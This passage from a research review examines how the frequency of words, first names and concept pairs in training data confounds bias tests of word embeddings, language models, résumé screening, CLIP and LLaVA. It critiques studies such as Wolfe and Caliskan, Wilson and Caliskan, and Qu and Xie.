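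The shuffled text casts doubt on this reading of the table, because GloVe produces the same kind of pattern when no word has male contexts. The result for the top 100 words is especially doubtful. Words such as "the" and "of" are among the most frequent in English, and Oyama and colleagues found that their neighbours are close to a random sample of the text. Without a shuffled version of the web text, nobody can say how far above 50% frequency alone would push the figures.

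But Valentini and colleagues agree that the larger number of male words is "a type of bias in itself", which researchers can measure by counting. They want to keep it separate from whether men and women appear in different contexts. The disagreement is therefore about what the embedding score measures.

Shuffled Wikipedia still contains three times as many male words as female ones, so a measure of how much the text is about men should not change, and the counts of "he" and "she" stay the same. The contexts no longer differ, so a measure of stereotypes should drop to zero, and the PMI score nearly does. The embedding score changes but does not drop to zero. After shuffling, frequent words lean male with GloVe, but rare words lean female. If the score measured men's larger share of the text, both would lean male.

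Frequency's effect on the score is an error when researchers want to know whether a text links nursing with women or Black names with unpleasant things, but it is part of what they should measure when they want to know how much of the text is about each group. It also matters to anyone checking a system that uses the embeddings, because the system works with the distorted cosines. Correcting for frequency would hide part of that system's behaviour, though the uncorrected score wouldn't show that the text's writers were biased.

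Simple counts can mislead too, because writers often use "he" for someone whose gender they don't know, as Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) point out in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*. They used fastText embeddings instead and found that words for people, such as "someone" and "humanity", lie closer to words for men than to words for women, with an effect size of 0.47. They give two reasons why frequency can't explain this. First, words for men were not significantly more frequent in their text. Second, less precise embeddings for words for women would add noise but not a consistent bias. The shuffling experiments contradict the second reason, since frequency does produce a consistent bias. The first is stronger, though a comparison with fewer than 40 words per gender could miss a fairly large difference in frequency.

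Some gender associations remain after controlling for word frequency. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, found that more abstract words had stronger male associations in 11 of 12 language models. For single words, the average correlation between concreteness and male association was −0.085, and the coefficient was −0.091 after controlling for word frequency. The relationship also held among words of similar frequency. It was stronger for phrases, but the frequency, length and part of speech of their words accounted for about half of it.

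## Rare first names in language models

Most association tests use first names to represent groups of people, and the names of women and minorities tend to be rarer in the text that models learn from. This rarity could explain most of what the word2vec embeddings of tweets seemed to show about regional bias. Rarity can affect newer language models in other ways, because they compute a new embedding for a name in every sentence and often split rare names into pieces.

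Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, looked for these effects in BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet. They took 3,757 first names from US mortgage applications, which record the applicant's race, and labeled each name with the race and gender of most people who have it. The models' developers had not released most of the training text, so the researchers counted the names in reconstructions of it. They used a 2017 copy of Wikipedia and a collection of books for BERT, and a large collection of web pages called C4 for T5.

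| Group | Median count in Wikipedia | Median count in C4 | Names that are one token in BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 28,455 | 163,014 | 62% |
| Black men | 21,857 | 125,743 | 56% |
| Asian men | 10,102 | 66,661 | 33% |
| Hispanic men | 8,384 | 30,760 | 33% |
| White women | 5,968 | 41,710 | 31% |
| Asian women | 5,660 | 32,257 | 22% |
| Hispanic women | 3,372 | 13,149 | 12% |
| Black women | 1,566 | 16,843 | 8% |

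Gender matters at least as much as race for how common a name is. Black men's names are more common than White women's in all four bodies of text that Wolfe and Caliskan counted, while Black women's names are about a tenth as common as White men's in C4. The frequency gap between Black and White names therefore differs between race tests that use only women's names and those that use only men's.

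### Whole names and names in pieces

The last column of the table depends on tokenization. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary is built by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common names end up as a single token, while rare ones stay split into several.

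Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, give the example of "Emily", which can be one token, and "Emilee", which can be split into "Emi" and "lee". A model learns the starting embedding of "Emily" from text that contains that name. It learns the embedding of "lee" from every word that includes this piece, and has to combine "Emi" and "lee" to recognise "Emilee".

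In Wolfe and Caliskan's data, a name's frequency correlated with whether it was a single token at 0.63 to 0.84, depending on the model. The name's length also matters. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) found that Asian first names averaged 4.4 letters and Black first names 6.5, which may be why many Asian names are single tokens in GPT-2 despite being fairly rare. Tokenization also varies by model, and "Nancy" is one token in BERT but can be two in GPT-2.

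Splitting a name into pieces can also affect how an embedding test scores it. Wolfe and Caliskan represented a split name by the average of its pieces' vectors. Suppose a name has two pieces whose vectors are at right angles, and each has a cosine of 0.20 with pleasant words and 0.22 with unpleasant ones. Their average is a shorter vector, which raises the cosines to 0.28 and 0.31. The gap between pleasant and unpleasant grows by 41%, although the associations of the individual pieces haven't changed. Wolfe and Caliskan's score for single names avoids this problem because it divides the gap by the spread of that name's own cosines, which grows by the same factor. The standard test divides by the spread across all names, so it would exaggerate the scores of whichever group has more split names. The effect should be smaller in practice, since the pieces of a name usually point in more similar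 directions than in this example.

### Rarity and unpleasantness

Wolfe and Caliskan measured how pleasant each name was by putting it in a neutral sentence ("This person's name is ...") and comparing its embedding with those of pleasant and unpleasant words. In BERT, these scores had a correlation of 0.49 with name frequency across the names of Asian, Black and Hispanic people, so rarer names tended to be closer to unpleasant words.

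This figure, highlighted in the abstract, is the largest of eight correlations from four models, each tested with two word lists. It came from BERT with a list of 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words. With a shorter list of eight each, the correlation in BERT was −0.02. The correlations with the long and short lists were 0.02 and 0.23 in T5, −0.14 and 0.02 in XLNet, and both close to zero in GPT-2.

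The names and the model were the same in both BERT tests, so the difference must come from the attribute words. If rarity made a name unpleasant in general, the effect should have appeared with both lists. Perhaps the unpleasant words in the longer list were themselves rare or split into pieces, and BERT places rare names near them for that reason. Wolfe and Caliskan did not test this.

For gender stereotypes, the relationship in BERT was reversed. The more common a woman's name was, the more closely BERT associated it with family rather than career (a correlation of −0.55). The same was true to a lesser degree in XLNet, but not in GPT-2 or T5. When a name appears often in the training text, a model has more chances to learn that it belongs to a woman and to link it with what the text associates with women. Higher frequency could therefore strengthen a stereotype about a name while making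 the name seem more pleasant.

### Names that change little with context

A language model should represent "Taylor" differently in a sentence about a football match and one about a funeral. Wolfe and Caliskan collected 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "Taylor", substituted each of the other names, and calculated the average cosine similarity between each name's 1,000 embeddings. Rarer names tended to have embeddings that were more alike across sentences. The correlation between a name's frequency and this similarity ranged from −0.52 to −0.76 across the models and layers they examined, a much more consistent result than the one for unpleasantness.

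Some of this effect may come from splitting names into pieces. Each piece's context includes the rest of the name, which is the same in all 1,000 sentences, so a split name's representation should vary less even if the model has learned the name well. In the BERT layer that best captured word meaning, the average cosine similarity was 0.84 for split names and 0.77 for whole ones.

Wolfe and Caliskan interpreted the result as overfitting, meaning that the model had tied rare names too closely to the few contexts they appeared in during training. Their evidence was that the embeddings of rare names changed more between the model's input and its later layers. This evidence no longer stands, because Wolfe (2022) reported in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* that a bug had affected the measurement and that the corrected version showed no significant correlation with frequency. The embeddings of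 rare names do vary less with context in these models, but this could just as well be because the models learned too little about the names.

### Separating splitting from race and gender

If Black women's names are rare and usually split into several tokens, a model could handle them differently because of the splitting or because of what it has learned about Black women. An and Rudinger tried to separate these two causes by sorting 686 names by race, gender and number of tokens in BERT (one, two or three), with up to 30 names in each group.

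The researchers tested the names in multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, where the right answer shouldn't depend on anyone's name. They generated millions of wrong answers and recorded which ones misled the model. With the name "Nichelle", for example, wrong answers containing the word "violent" misled the model 183 times out of 5,457, or 3.4%. For each name, they calculated this rate for 736 words.

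The researchers then checked whether they could tell from these lists which group a name belonged to. For each of two groups, they picked three random names and averaged their lists. They then assigned every name to the group whose average was closer to the name's own list. If the model handled both groups alike, about half of these assignments would be right.

For BERT, accuracy was close to 100% in nearly all comparisons, including those in which only one factor differed. Single-token names of Black women were perfectly separable from single-token names of White women, so splitting can't explain the whole difference between these groups. One-token and three-token names of Black women were also separable, which means that race and gender can't explain all the differences between names either. The exceptions included single-token names of Asian men and Asian women, which the method could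 not distinguish. The results for GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, were similar but weaker.

An and Rudinger did not match the names on how often they appear in the training text, and single-token names are mostly the common ones. An apparent effect of splitting a name into several tokens could therefore be an effect of its frequency. Frequency could also explain some of the difference between Black and White names with equal numbers of tokens. High accuracy shows only that the error patterns differ, not that the model made worse assumptions about one group.

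An and Rudinger also tried to remove the differences by training BERT further on questions in which names from all the groups appeared equally often. This made the training set 16 times larger but had little effect, presumably because the model had already learned the differences from its original training text.

### Names with a famous bearer

A first name can be common in text because many people have it or because the news often mentions one person who does. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, tested which word language models predicted after a first name. After "Donald" alone, the largest version of GPT-2 gave "Trump" a probability of 71%. The probability rose to 99% when the sentence began like a news report, and was still 34% when the speaker was introducing a best friend called Donald.

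The effect depends on what share of a first name's uses refer to one person. News media mentioned Donald Trump almost eight times as often as Hillary Clinton, but "Clinton" had an 81% probability of following "Hillary" alone, because few other people have that name. Robert Mueller was in the news nearly as often as Clinton, but "Robert" is one of the most common names in the United States, and the most likely next word after it had a probability of only 2%.

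Models also write about people with such names in the tone of the news. Shwartz and colleagues had each model write 50 continuations of "Donald is a" and of the same phrase with other names, and scored them with a program that detects negative sentiment. In the medium-sized GPT-2, the average score was 0.63 for Donald and 0.35 across all names, a difference of about 3.5 standard deviations. The training text seems to matter a good deal, since the original GPT, which was trained on fiction, never predicted a newsmaker's surname from the first name alone.

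These associations can affect other tasks. When Shwartz and colleagues swapped the two names in short reading-comprehension questions, one version of RoBERTa changed its answer 16% of the time. A larger version trained on puzzles in which names are interchangeable changed its answer 2.5% of the time.

Names matched on frequency can still differ in whom they refer to. Mentions of one name may be spread across thousands of private individuals, while mentions of another refer mostly to a single politician. An association test using the second name would partly measure how the press writes about that politician.

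### Single tokens and popularity in newer models

Tokenizers now have larger vocabularies, but they still split most names into multiple tokens. Nayeem and Rafiei checked 497,583 first names, mainly from Florida voter records, in the tokenizers of 12 language models. Only 23,095 names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 were in all 12. The number of single-token names ranged from about 5,000 in DeepSeek-V3.2 to about 20,000 in Aya-Expanse.

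They then looked at 7,469 fairly common names with a clear link to one race and gender. Of the White men's names, 64.8% were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 12.1% of the Black women's names. Part of this gap comes from how many people have each name and how long the name is. The odds of being a single token were 0.24 times as high for Black names as for White names before any adjustment, and 0.42 times as high after adjusting for these two factors and gender.

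Nayeem and Rafiei measured frequency by counting Florida voters, but a tokenizer's vocabulary depends on counts in text, so their results don't show that tokenizers treat names differently when they are equally common in text. Men's names had 3.4 times the odds of women's after the adjustment, as one would expect if people write more about men. The Black-White ratio could have a similar explanation.

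To test whether splitting names matters inside the models, the researchers formed 200 pairs of names, matching the names in each pair by racial and gender group. Each pair had one single-token name and one that the tokenizers split into two or three pieces, and the two were similar in length and in how many voters had them. The researchers gave the models a short description of someone, such as a job applicant, followed by "In one adjective, [name] seems". They took the probabilities of adjectives such as "competent" and "weak" at a middle layer, weighted each probability by how favourable the adjective was, and added up the results. For a medical case, they reversed the weights so that a higher score meant more concern about the patient.

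The table shows how much higher single-token names scored than split names across 100 pairs that were not used to choose the adjectives or the layer. The last two columns are averages over the three models.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-3B | Average, middle layer | Average, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | 0.366 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.131 | −0.027 |
| Hiring | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.072 | −0.100 |
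| Medical concern | 0.170 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.059 | −0.213 |
| Lending | 0.154 | 0.002 | −0.003 | 0.051 | 0.081 |

The paper emphasises that all four averages at the middle layer are positive, but Qwen accounts for over 90% of each. At the output, where the model produces its next word, the hiring result reverses and favours the split names, and the fellowship difference is no longer distinguishable from zero. The study therefore gives good evidence that splitting is associated with differences inside some models, but little evidence that a split name leads to worse treatment. Training exposure also remains a problem, because a name usually becomes a single token by being common in text. Pairs with equal numbers of voters therefore probably still differ in how often they appear in the training data.

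In a simpler experiment, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026, *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*) found an effect of a name's popularity but none of splitting the name. They asked models which of two names better fitted a sentence, such as one about a person who had just turned 45. They used 30 sentences and drew the names from the 500 most popular for each gender in the 1980s and the 2010s. The abstract mentions six models, but the results cover five, with 60,000 responses each.

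All five models chose more popular names more often. In the paper's results table, popularity multiplied the odds of choosing a name by 1.03 to 1.79, depending on the model, but the text gives a maximum of 3.20. Gender and age generally had larger effects than popularity. Race had a smaller one, and in two models it slightly favoured names less associated with White people. The order of the names had the largest effect. The odds of choosing the first name were 2.5 to 22 times the odds of choosing the second.

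The number of tokens made no visible difference. But the 500 most popular names are all fairly common, so the study provides little evidence about names that rarely appear in training data. The effect of popularity is more surprising, given this narrow range. The study measured popularity by number of births, so the effect could reflect how often the names appear in training data or how many real people of the right age have them.

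### Name frequency in résumé screening

The choice of names can reverse the result of a test. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, added names to the top of 554 real résumés and used three embedding models to compare the résumés with 571 job descriptions. For each job, they selected the 10% of résumés with the highest cosine similarity and tested whether Black and White names were equally represented. They ran 27 tests, one for each combination of nine occupations and three models.

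The researchers counted names in Dolma, a public collection of 3.1 trillion tokens, because the training data for the underlying model, Mistral-7B, is not public. In the main experiment, the White names were about 5.5 times as frequent as the Black ones, which matches the ratio of White to Black people in the US population. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. The researchers then kept the Black names and replaced the White ones with names that were equally frequent in Dolma. After this change, Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of the tests and White names in 22.2%.

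The new White names differ from the first set in more than frequency, so frequency may not explain the bias. The first set included John, Kevin, Sarah and Anna, while the second included Wilbert, Ernie, Ethel and Mildred, names that may suggest an older applicant. Researchers who match names in human tests have the same difficulty.

The counts are also a poor guide to how often a word is used as a name. "May" appears 281 million times in Dolma and "Sarah" 30 million times, but "May Williams" appears 4,494 times and "Sarah Williams" 32,882 times. All the applicants had the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans. Some full names belong to famous people. "Jerome" and "Ricky" are almost equally frequent, but "Ricky Williams", the name of a well-known American football player, is more than three times as frequent as "Jerome Williams". "Mohammad Williams"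 appears only three times, so a model might respond to the unusual combination rather than to either name.

Real White applicants tend to have more common names, so the first experiment is closer to what would happen if an employer used these models. The second is better for testing whether the models respond to race independently of name frequency, although the names also differ in other ways, which limits what we can conclude from it.

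Later audits still tend to choose names by how clearly they indicate a group. For example, *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each combination of race and gender, from a list based on voter and mortgage records, and adds common surnames with strong racial associations. A résumé without a name can be a useful baseline. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that some models gave lower scores to résumés with names than to the same résumés without them, while others gave higher scores. Adding a name can thus change a score whichever group the name suggests, and comparing only Black and White names would miss this.

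### Names as stimuli for vision-language models

All these studies tested text-only models, but CLIP's text encoder also uses byte-pair encoding, with a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, so it will also split many rare names into several tokens. A first name in a caption may also carry little information about what is in the picture.

Suppose CLIP has learned the White names in a test but has barely learned the Black ones. Its embeddings for the Black names would contain little information about the people who have them, and might be about equally close to pleasant and unpleasant pictures. If the White names were closer to the pleasant pictures than to the unpleasant ones, the test would show a preference for White names, even though the model had no negative association with Black ones. Because the score only compares the two groups, researchers should also report each group's average association.

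Researchers can also check whether the model associates each name with the intended group, much as psychologists check whether participants can sort the names. If the embedding of "Latoya" is no closer to photographs of Black women than to photographs of White women, the name doesn't represent the group in that model, and its association with pleasant pictures is not evidence about race. Passing this check would not rule out a frequency effect, so it would still help to count how often each name appears in the captions and compare names with similar counts and numbers of tokens. These checks matter for association tests on CLIP models that use names to represent groups. Tests that use photographs avoid the problem of names being split into several tokens, though the number of pictures of each group in the training data can still affect the results.

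## Common and rare pairs of concepts in CLIP and LLaVA

A photograph in an association test shows clothes, tools and a setting as well as a person's group, and CLIP may recognise some of these better than others. Two studies from 2024 measured how CLIP's recognition of a single concept depends on how often the concept appears in training data. Later studies examined whether recognition also depends on which other concepts appear with it.

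### Single concepts

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, collected 4,029 concepts from 27 standard test sets. Most were objects, but some were scenes or actions, such as brushing teeth. The researchers counted a concept in an image-caption pair only if the caption contained the word and an image-tagging program also found it in the picture. Ten CLIP models trained on four public data sets all showed much the same relation:

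accuracy = a + b × log(frequency)

Each tenfold increase in frequency adds the same number of percentage points, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples helps as much as going from 100,000 to a million. This relation held when the researchers removed the 50 million training pairs most similar to the test images, and it also appeared in models trained only on synthetic pictures and captions. Zajonc's participants came to like words more with repetition, following the same kind of logarithmic curve.

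In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) found a similar relation by counting LAION captions for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. They used language models to list synonyms for each class and to discard irrelevant captions, such as those about Tiger Woods when counting tigers. CLIP models classify 60–80% of ImageNet pictures correctly overall, but less than 10% for more than ten classes, including the night snake.

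Rare concepts may also be harder for other reasons. For example, a night snake looks much like other snakes, however many captions mention it. In one experiment, Parashar and colleagues replaced class names with more common synonyms, such as "cash machine" with "ATM", which is ten times as frequent in LAION, and accuracy improved. The model and the photographs were the same, so the difficulty of the pictures can't explain the gain. However, the experiment tests only how familiar CLIP is with the word, not how many pictures of cash machines it needs.

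Both studies plotted average accuracy within frequency bands, which hides how much accuracy varies among concepts of similar frequency. Wen and colleagues correlated frequency with accuracy across individual classes. In their small controlled training runs, the rank correlations lay between roughly 0.25 and 0.6, and were lower in public CLIP models trained on more data. CLIP also didn't predict common classes noticeably more often than rare ones, so it isn't simply giving the most common answer.

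Better models seem to depend less on frequency. Udandarao and colleagues built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, and ran 40 CLIP models on it. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet. Among the larger models, though, accuracy on the rare concepts rose 1.58 points for each point gained on ImageNet, so the gap was smaller for better models.

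### Why raw pair counts mislead

Many rare pairs of concepts contain a rare concept, so if rare concepts are hard to recognise, rare pairs will seem hard too. A study that related accuracy to raw pair counts could simply reproduce the result for single concepts. To avoid this, Qu and Xie used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which corrects for how common each word is.

PMI still depends partly on word frequency, but this probably makes the effect Qu and Xie report harder to detect. Two words that each appear in 20,000 of LAION's 400 million captions would appear together in only one by chance, so if they never do, that is little evidence of anything but chance. Qu and Xie add one to every pair count, which keeps the PMI of such a pair close to zero. Only pairs of common words can have a very low PMI, and CLIP should recognise common words more easily. If CLIP still does worse on low-PMI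 pairs, the rarity of the individual words is unlikely to be the reason.

### From caption words to test images

Qu and Xie dropped the rarer caption words, leaving 21,718, which form more than 200 million possible pairs. They kept the pairs in which exactly one word matched an ImageNet class, including pairs whose words never appear together in LAION. The other word, which they call the accessory, had to be a noun or adjective for something a picture can show. They used a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to check this, keeping words such as "fertilizer" and rejecting words such as "success".

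They took 200,000 of the remaining pairs, across the range of PMI. Llama wrote a one-sentence caption for each pair, and the image generator Flux.1-dev made a picture from the caption. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M then assigned each picture to an ImageNet class. In one picture with a low PMI, melted butter drips onto a music speaker, and CLIP classified the speaker as a joystick. In another, a cable is wrapped around the base of a speaker, and CLIP classified the speaker correctly.

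The paper gives speakers and butter a PMI of −23.8, and speakers and cables a PMI of −19.1. These values are so low because its formula divides by the number of words instead of the usual number of captions. If the logarithms are natural, this lowers every value by about 19, which doesn't affect the correlations. Without that shift, the values would mean that speakers and cables appear together about as often as chance predicts, and speakers and butter about a hundredth as often.

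Caption words can also misrepresent what is in the pictures. The pair "chart" and "pot pie" has a PMI of −16.3, roughly 17 times the chance rate. Qu and Xie matched each class by the last word of its name, so every caption about a pie chart would count as "pot pie", although CLIP's training images presumably include very few actual pies with charts.

Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of images with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. In relative terms the difference was 30%, which suggests accuracies of about 47% and 33%. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. With PMI averaged over all the pairs of words in a caption, the gap grew to 18 points and the correlation to 0.99.

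### How strong a correlation of 0.97 is

Qu and Xie must have calculated the correlation of 0.97 by grouping images with similar PMI and using the average accuracy of each group, though they don't mention averaging. If PMI almost completely determined whether CLIP recognises an object, the gap would be far larger than 14 points.

The correlation across single images can be estimated from the gap:

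1. If PMI values follow a bell curve, the top 5% lie on average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, and the bottom 5% lie equally far below it. The 14 points are therefore spread over about 4.1 standard deviations, or 3.4 points for each.
2. CLIP's answer to a single image is right or wrong. At an accuracy of around 40%, such results have a standard deviation of 49 points.
3. The correlation across single images is then 3.4 / 49, or about 0.07. If the PMI values are spread evenly over their range, it is about 0.09.

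PMI therefore accounts for less than 1% of the variation in whether CLIP gets a single image right. Averaging removes nearly all the other variation. With 20 groups of 10,000 images each, chance would move a group's accuracy by only about half a point, so even a gentle slope would give a correlation close to 1. The correlation of 0.97 shows that average accuracy rises steadily with PMI. The size of that rise is 14 points.

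The effect is still substantial for pairs at the extremes. If CLIP recognises an object about half the time in ordinary pairs, it recognises that object about a third of the time in very unusual pairs.

The image generator may cause some of this. Flux, like CLIP, learned from existing pictures, and it may draw a speaker less clearly when the caption describes it as covered with butter. CLIP would then be failing because the speaker is badly drawn. Qu and Xie acknowledge that generators may handle uncommon prompts poorly.

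Some of the effect also follows from CLIP's training objective. In theory, a perfectly trained CLIP scores an image and a caption by their PMI. Butter in a picture makes a caption about speakers less likely, so it should lower the score of "speaker". This should hardly matter when the speaker is in plain view. If the speaker is small or half hidden, using the context is sensible and will cause errors mainly on rare combinations.

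A larger model narrows the gap only slightly. Qu and Xie compared four CLIP models of different sizes, all trained on LAION-400M, and the gap fell from 14.8 points in the smallest to 13.4 in the largest.

### Objects pasted into real photographs

Qu and Xie tested CLIP on real photographs from ImageNet, pasting a small object into each one at a random position. They generated the object on a white background, cut it out, and scaled it to at most a tenth of the photograph's size. For each class, they chose objects with a range of PMI values.

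The main object now comes from a real photograph, so errors can't come from a poor drawing of it. The pasted object may cover part of it, but its position is random and should not depend on PMI. Accuracy was still 10 points lower for the lowest PMI values than for the highest. This test gives better evidence than the generated images did that CLIP itself responds to the combination. However, the pasted objects could differ in other ways, such as how eye-catching they are.

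The correlation here was 0.75. The difference between this and 0.97 is only weak evidence about the strength of the effect, because correlations between group averages depend heavily on the number of images in each group. The two gaps, 10 and 14 points, are easier to compare.

The researchers then trained CLIP further on ImageNet photographs with objects pasted into them. On new photographs with pasted objects, the gap fell from 10 points to 1. On the generated images, the results were almost the same as after equivalent training on unedited photographs. Qu and Xie suggest that the two sets of images test different aspects of the model. CLIP may have learned to ignore small cut-outs that don't belong in a scene. That would not help with a generated image of butter on a speaker, where the butter is part of the scene.

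In *Worse Together*, the later conference version of their study, Qu and Xie describe training on data with a broad range of PMI values as a promising way to make CLIP more robust. The result from the generated images is a reason for caution, because a fix that works for one way of combining two objects may not work for another.

### Combinations missing from the training data

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, reached a more favourable conclusion about CLIP. They selected captioned photographs from two standard datasets. The objects in each had all appeared in a model's training data, but never all together. When CLIP had to find the right photograph for a caption, it did about as well on these new combinations as on familiar ones. It did slightly worse at finding the right caption for a photograph.

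What predicted success was how often the individual objects appeared. Wiedemer and colleagues combined their counts in a geometric mean, which for two objects is the square root of the product:

average frequency = √(f₁ × f₂)

If a dataset has a million examples of one object and 100 of another, the geometric mean is 10,000, far below the ordinary average of about 500,000. So one rare object is enough to make a combination difficult, however common the other is.

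This finding seems to conflict with Qu and Xie's because the two studies measure different things. A combination can be missing from the training data simply because its objects are rare. If two objects each appear in 1,000 of 12 million image-text pairs, we would expect them to appear together by chance in only 0.08 pairs, so their never appearing together is no evidence about whether they belong together. Qu and Xie's lowest PMI values come from common objects that appear together far less often than chance predicts.

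Wiedemer and colleagues also define a new combination loosely. If a caption mentions a dog, a sofa and a guitar, the combination counts as new if CLIP has never seen all three together, even if it has seen each pair thousands of times. The test was also lenient, since CLIP succeeded if the right answer was among its top ten. An effect that accounts for less than 1% of the variation between images could easily go unnoticed under these conditions.

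So CLIP learns objects separately to a useful degree, but the things they usually appear with still affect its answers. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, 2025) similarly found that CLIP performed better than chance but imperfectly on new combinations.

Combinations matter more when CLIP has to connect a property with the right object, such as when telling a red car beside a blue house from a blue car beside a red house. Peng, Uselis and colleagues tested nine CLIP models on synthetic images in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*. Accuracy fell steadily from test items in which the model had seen every link between object and property to items in which it had seen none.

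They also found that a popular test of this ability partly rewards choosing common descriptions. The correct captions contained links found in COCO, a public set of captioned photographs, in 79.8% of cases, compared with 41.8% for the wrong captions. A model could therefore score well by choosing the more common description, with little use of the picture. Tests of social bias can have the same flaw if the correct description is usually the stereotypical one.

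### LLaVA

Chat models that accept pictures often use CLIP to process them. In LLaVA, CLIP turns the picture into embeddings, a small network converts these into a form a language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. If CLIP represents an unusual combination of concepts badly, LLaVA may give a wrong answer about it.

The standard version, LLaVA-1.5-7B, uses OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data are not public. Qu and Xie therefore trained a second version using a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. They tested both versions on TextVQA, which asks about text in images, and VQAv2, which asks general questions about photographs. For each question, they averaged the PMI of all pairs of words drawn from the question and its correct answer. For the question "who is wearing glasses?" and the answer "woman", the words are "wear", "glasses" and "woman".

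The table shows the results. The gap is again the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the top and bottom 5% of PMI values. All PMI values come from LAION-400M.

| Questions | CLIP trained on LAION: correlation | Gap | OpenAI's CLIP: correlation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 0.70 | 15 | 0.76 | 10 |
| VQAv2, open questions | 0.62 | 15 | 0.73 | 13 |
| VQAv2, yes or no | 0.80 | 4 | not given | not given |

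Qu and Xie attribute these gaps to CLIP, but the language model could produce them too. When the words of a question and its answer have a high PMI, one can often guess the answer without the picture. For example, yellow is the obvious guess for "what colour is the banana?" The language model was trained on a lot of text in which such words appear together, so it should do better on high-PMI questions even with a perfect image encoder. Asking the same questions without the pictures would show how much of the gaps comes from guessing.

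The experiment with different sizes of CLIP doesn't settle this either. Replacing the smallest CLIP with the largest reduced LLaVA's gap from 15.8 to 14.0 points on the open questions and from 16.1 to 15.3 on TextVQA, with no consistent trend in between. Larger CLIP models may have nearly the same weakness, or most of the gap may not come from CLIP.

LLaVA also seems to lean towards "yes" when the things in a question often appear together. Among questions whose correct answer was "yes", the rate of "yes" answers had a correlation of 0.77 with the PMI of the words in the question. Qu and Xie conclude that the model tends to say "yes" to high-PMI questions whatever the picture shows. But better recognition of common pairs could also produce this correlation, because it covers only questions for which "yes" is right. More wrong "yes" answers to high-PMI questions would be clearer evidence that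 the model leans towards "yes".

If LLaVA does lean toward answering "yes" for common pairs of concepts, this would affect its answers to yes-or-no questions about people. Where captions link nursing with women, for example, it would answer "yes" more readily to "Is the woman a nurse?" than to "Is the man a nurse?". When the right answer is "yes", this would raise accuracy for women and lower it for men. A bias test should therefore include pictures where the right answer is "no", and report wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers separately for each group.

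### People in unusual roles

Qu and Xie studied pairs of objects and did not compare social groups, but the same mechanism should apply to a photograph of a man working as a nurse. If "man" and "nurse" appear together less often than expected by chance, CLIP should recognise him as a nurse less often than it recognises a woman in the same uniform. A researcher would see a gender stereotype in this result, but it would also be an ordinary frequency effect, like the one that caused a buttered speaker to be mistaken for a joystick.

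The effect should usually be smaller for pairs like "nurse" and "woman" than for the most extreme object pairs. In the earlier example of a million captions, "nurse" appeared with "woman" four times as often as chance predicts. If it appeared with "man" a third as often as chance predicts, the difference would be twelvefold. The difference between how often "speaker" appeared with cables and with butter was about a hundredfold. Actual counts for men and women in LAION may differ from this example, and captions often leave out a person's gender.

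A researcher could test whether CLIP treats gender differently from other context by comparing male nurses with nurses in an unusual setting. The setting, perhaps a beach, should have a PMI with "nurse" as low as that of "man". If CLIP misses female nurses on beaches about as often as male nurses on hospital wards, the rarity of the pair probably explains its errors with men. If it misses the men much more often, rarity alone doesn't explain the difference.

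An image search that uses CLIP would still harm male nurses by leaving them out, even if speakers have the same problem. But the outcome would change the likely remedy. If the pair is too rare, adding pictures of men as nurses should help, whereas adding pictures of men in general would do little and would further lower the PMI of "man" and "nurse".

Clothes and backgrounds in photographs can also affect association tests. If a test's photographs of men show more suits and offices than its photographs of women, CLIP may place the men closer to career words because of the suits and offices. The face version of the race IAT used similarly dressed people from one website, and tests on CLIP need similar controls. Editing the same background and clothes into every picture would be stricter, although the edits may create combinations that are rare in CLIP's training data.

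### Public counts for closed models

The companies behind the leading models of 2026 do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot count how often two concepts appear together in it. Researchers use counts from public data instead, which is reasonable if large web data sets resemble each other. For single concepts, they do to some extent. Udandarao and colleagues found correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between the concept counts of four public data sets.

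The correlations between LAION-400M and the three smaller sets were the lowest, at 0.63 to 0.76, so LAION counts account for about 40 to 58% of the variation in the other sets. We can use these counts to identify concepts that are probably rare everywhere, but not to determine how common a particular word is in a closed data set.

Concept counts from public data have predicted where some closed models are less accurate. Parashar and colleagues found that OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's MetaCLIP, both trained on private data, were also less accurate on classes that are rare in LAION. GPT-4V, a leading chat model at the time, failed to recognise a night snake, which they had identified as rare from LAION captions. In the test of 290 rare concepts, the models with closed data also lost accuracy. These results don't show whether the models of 2026 still have trouble with the same concepts.

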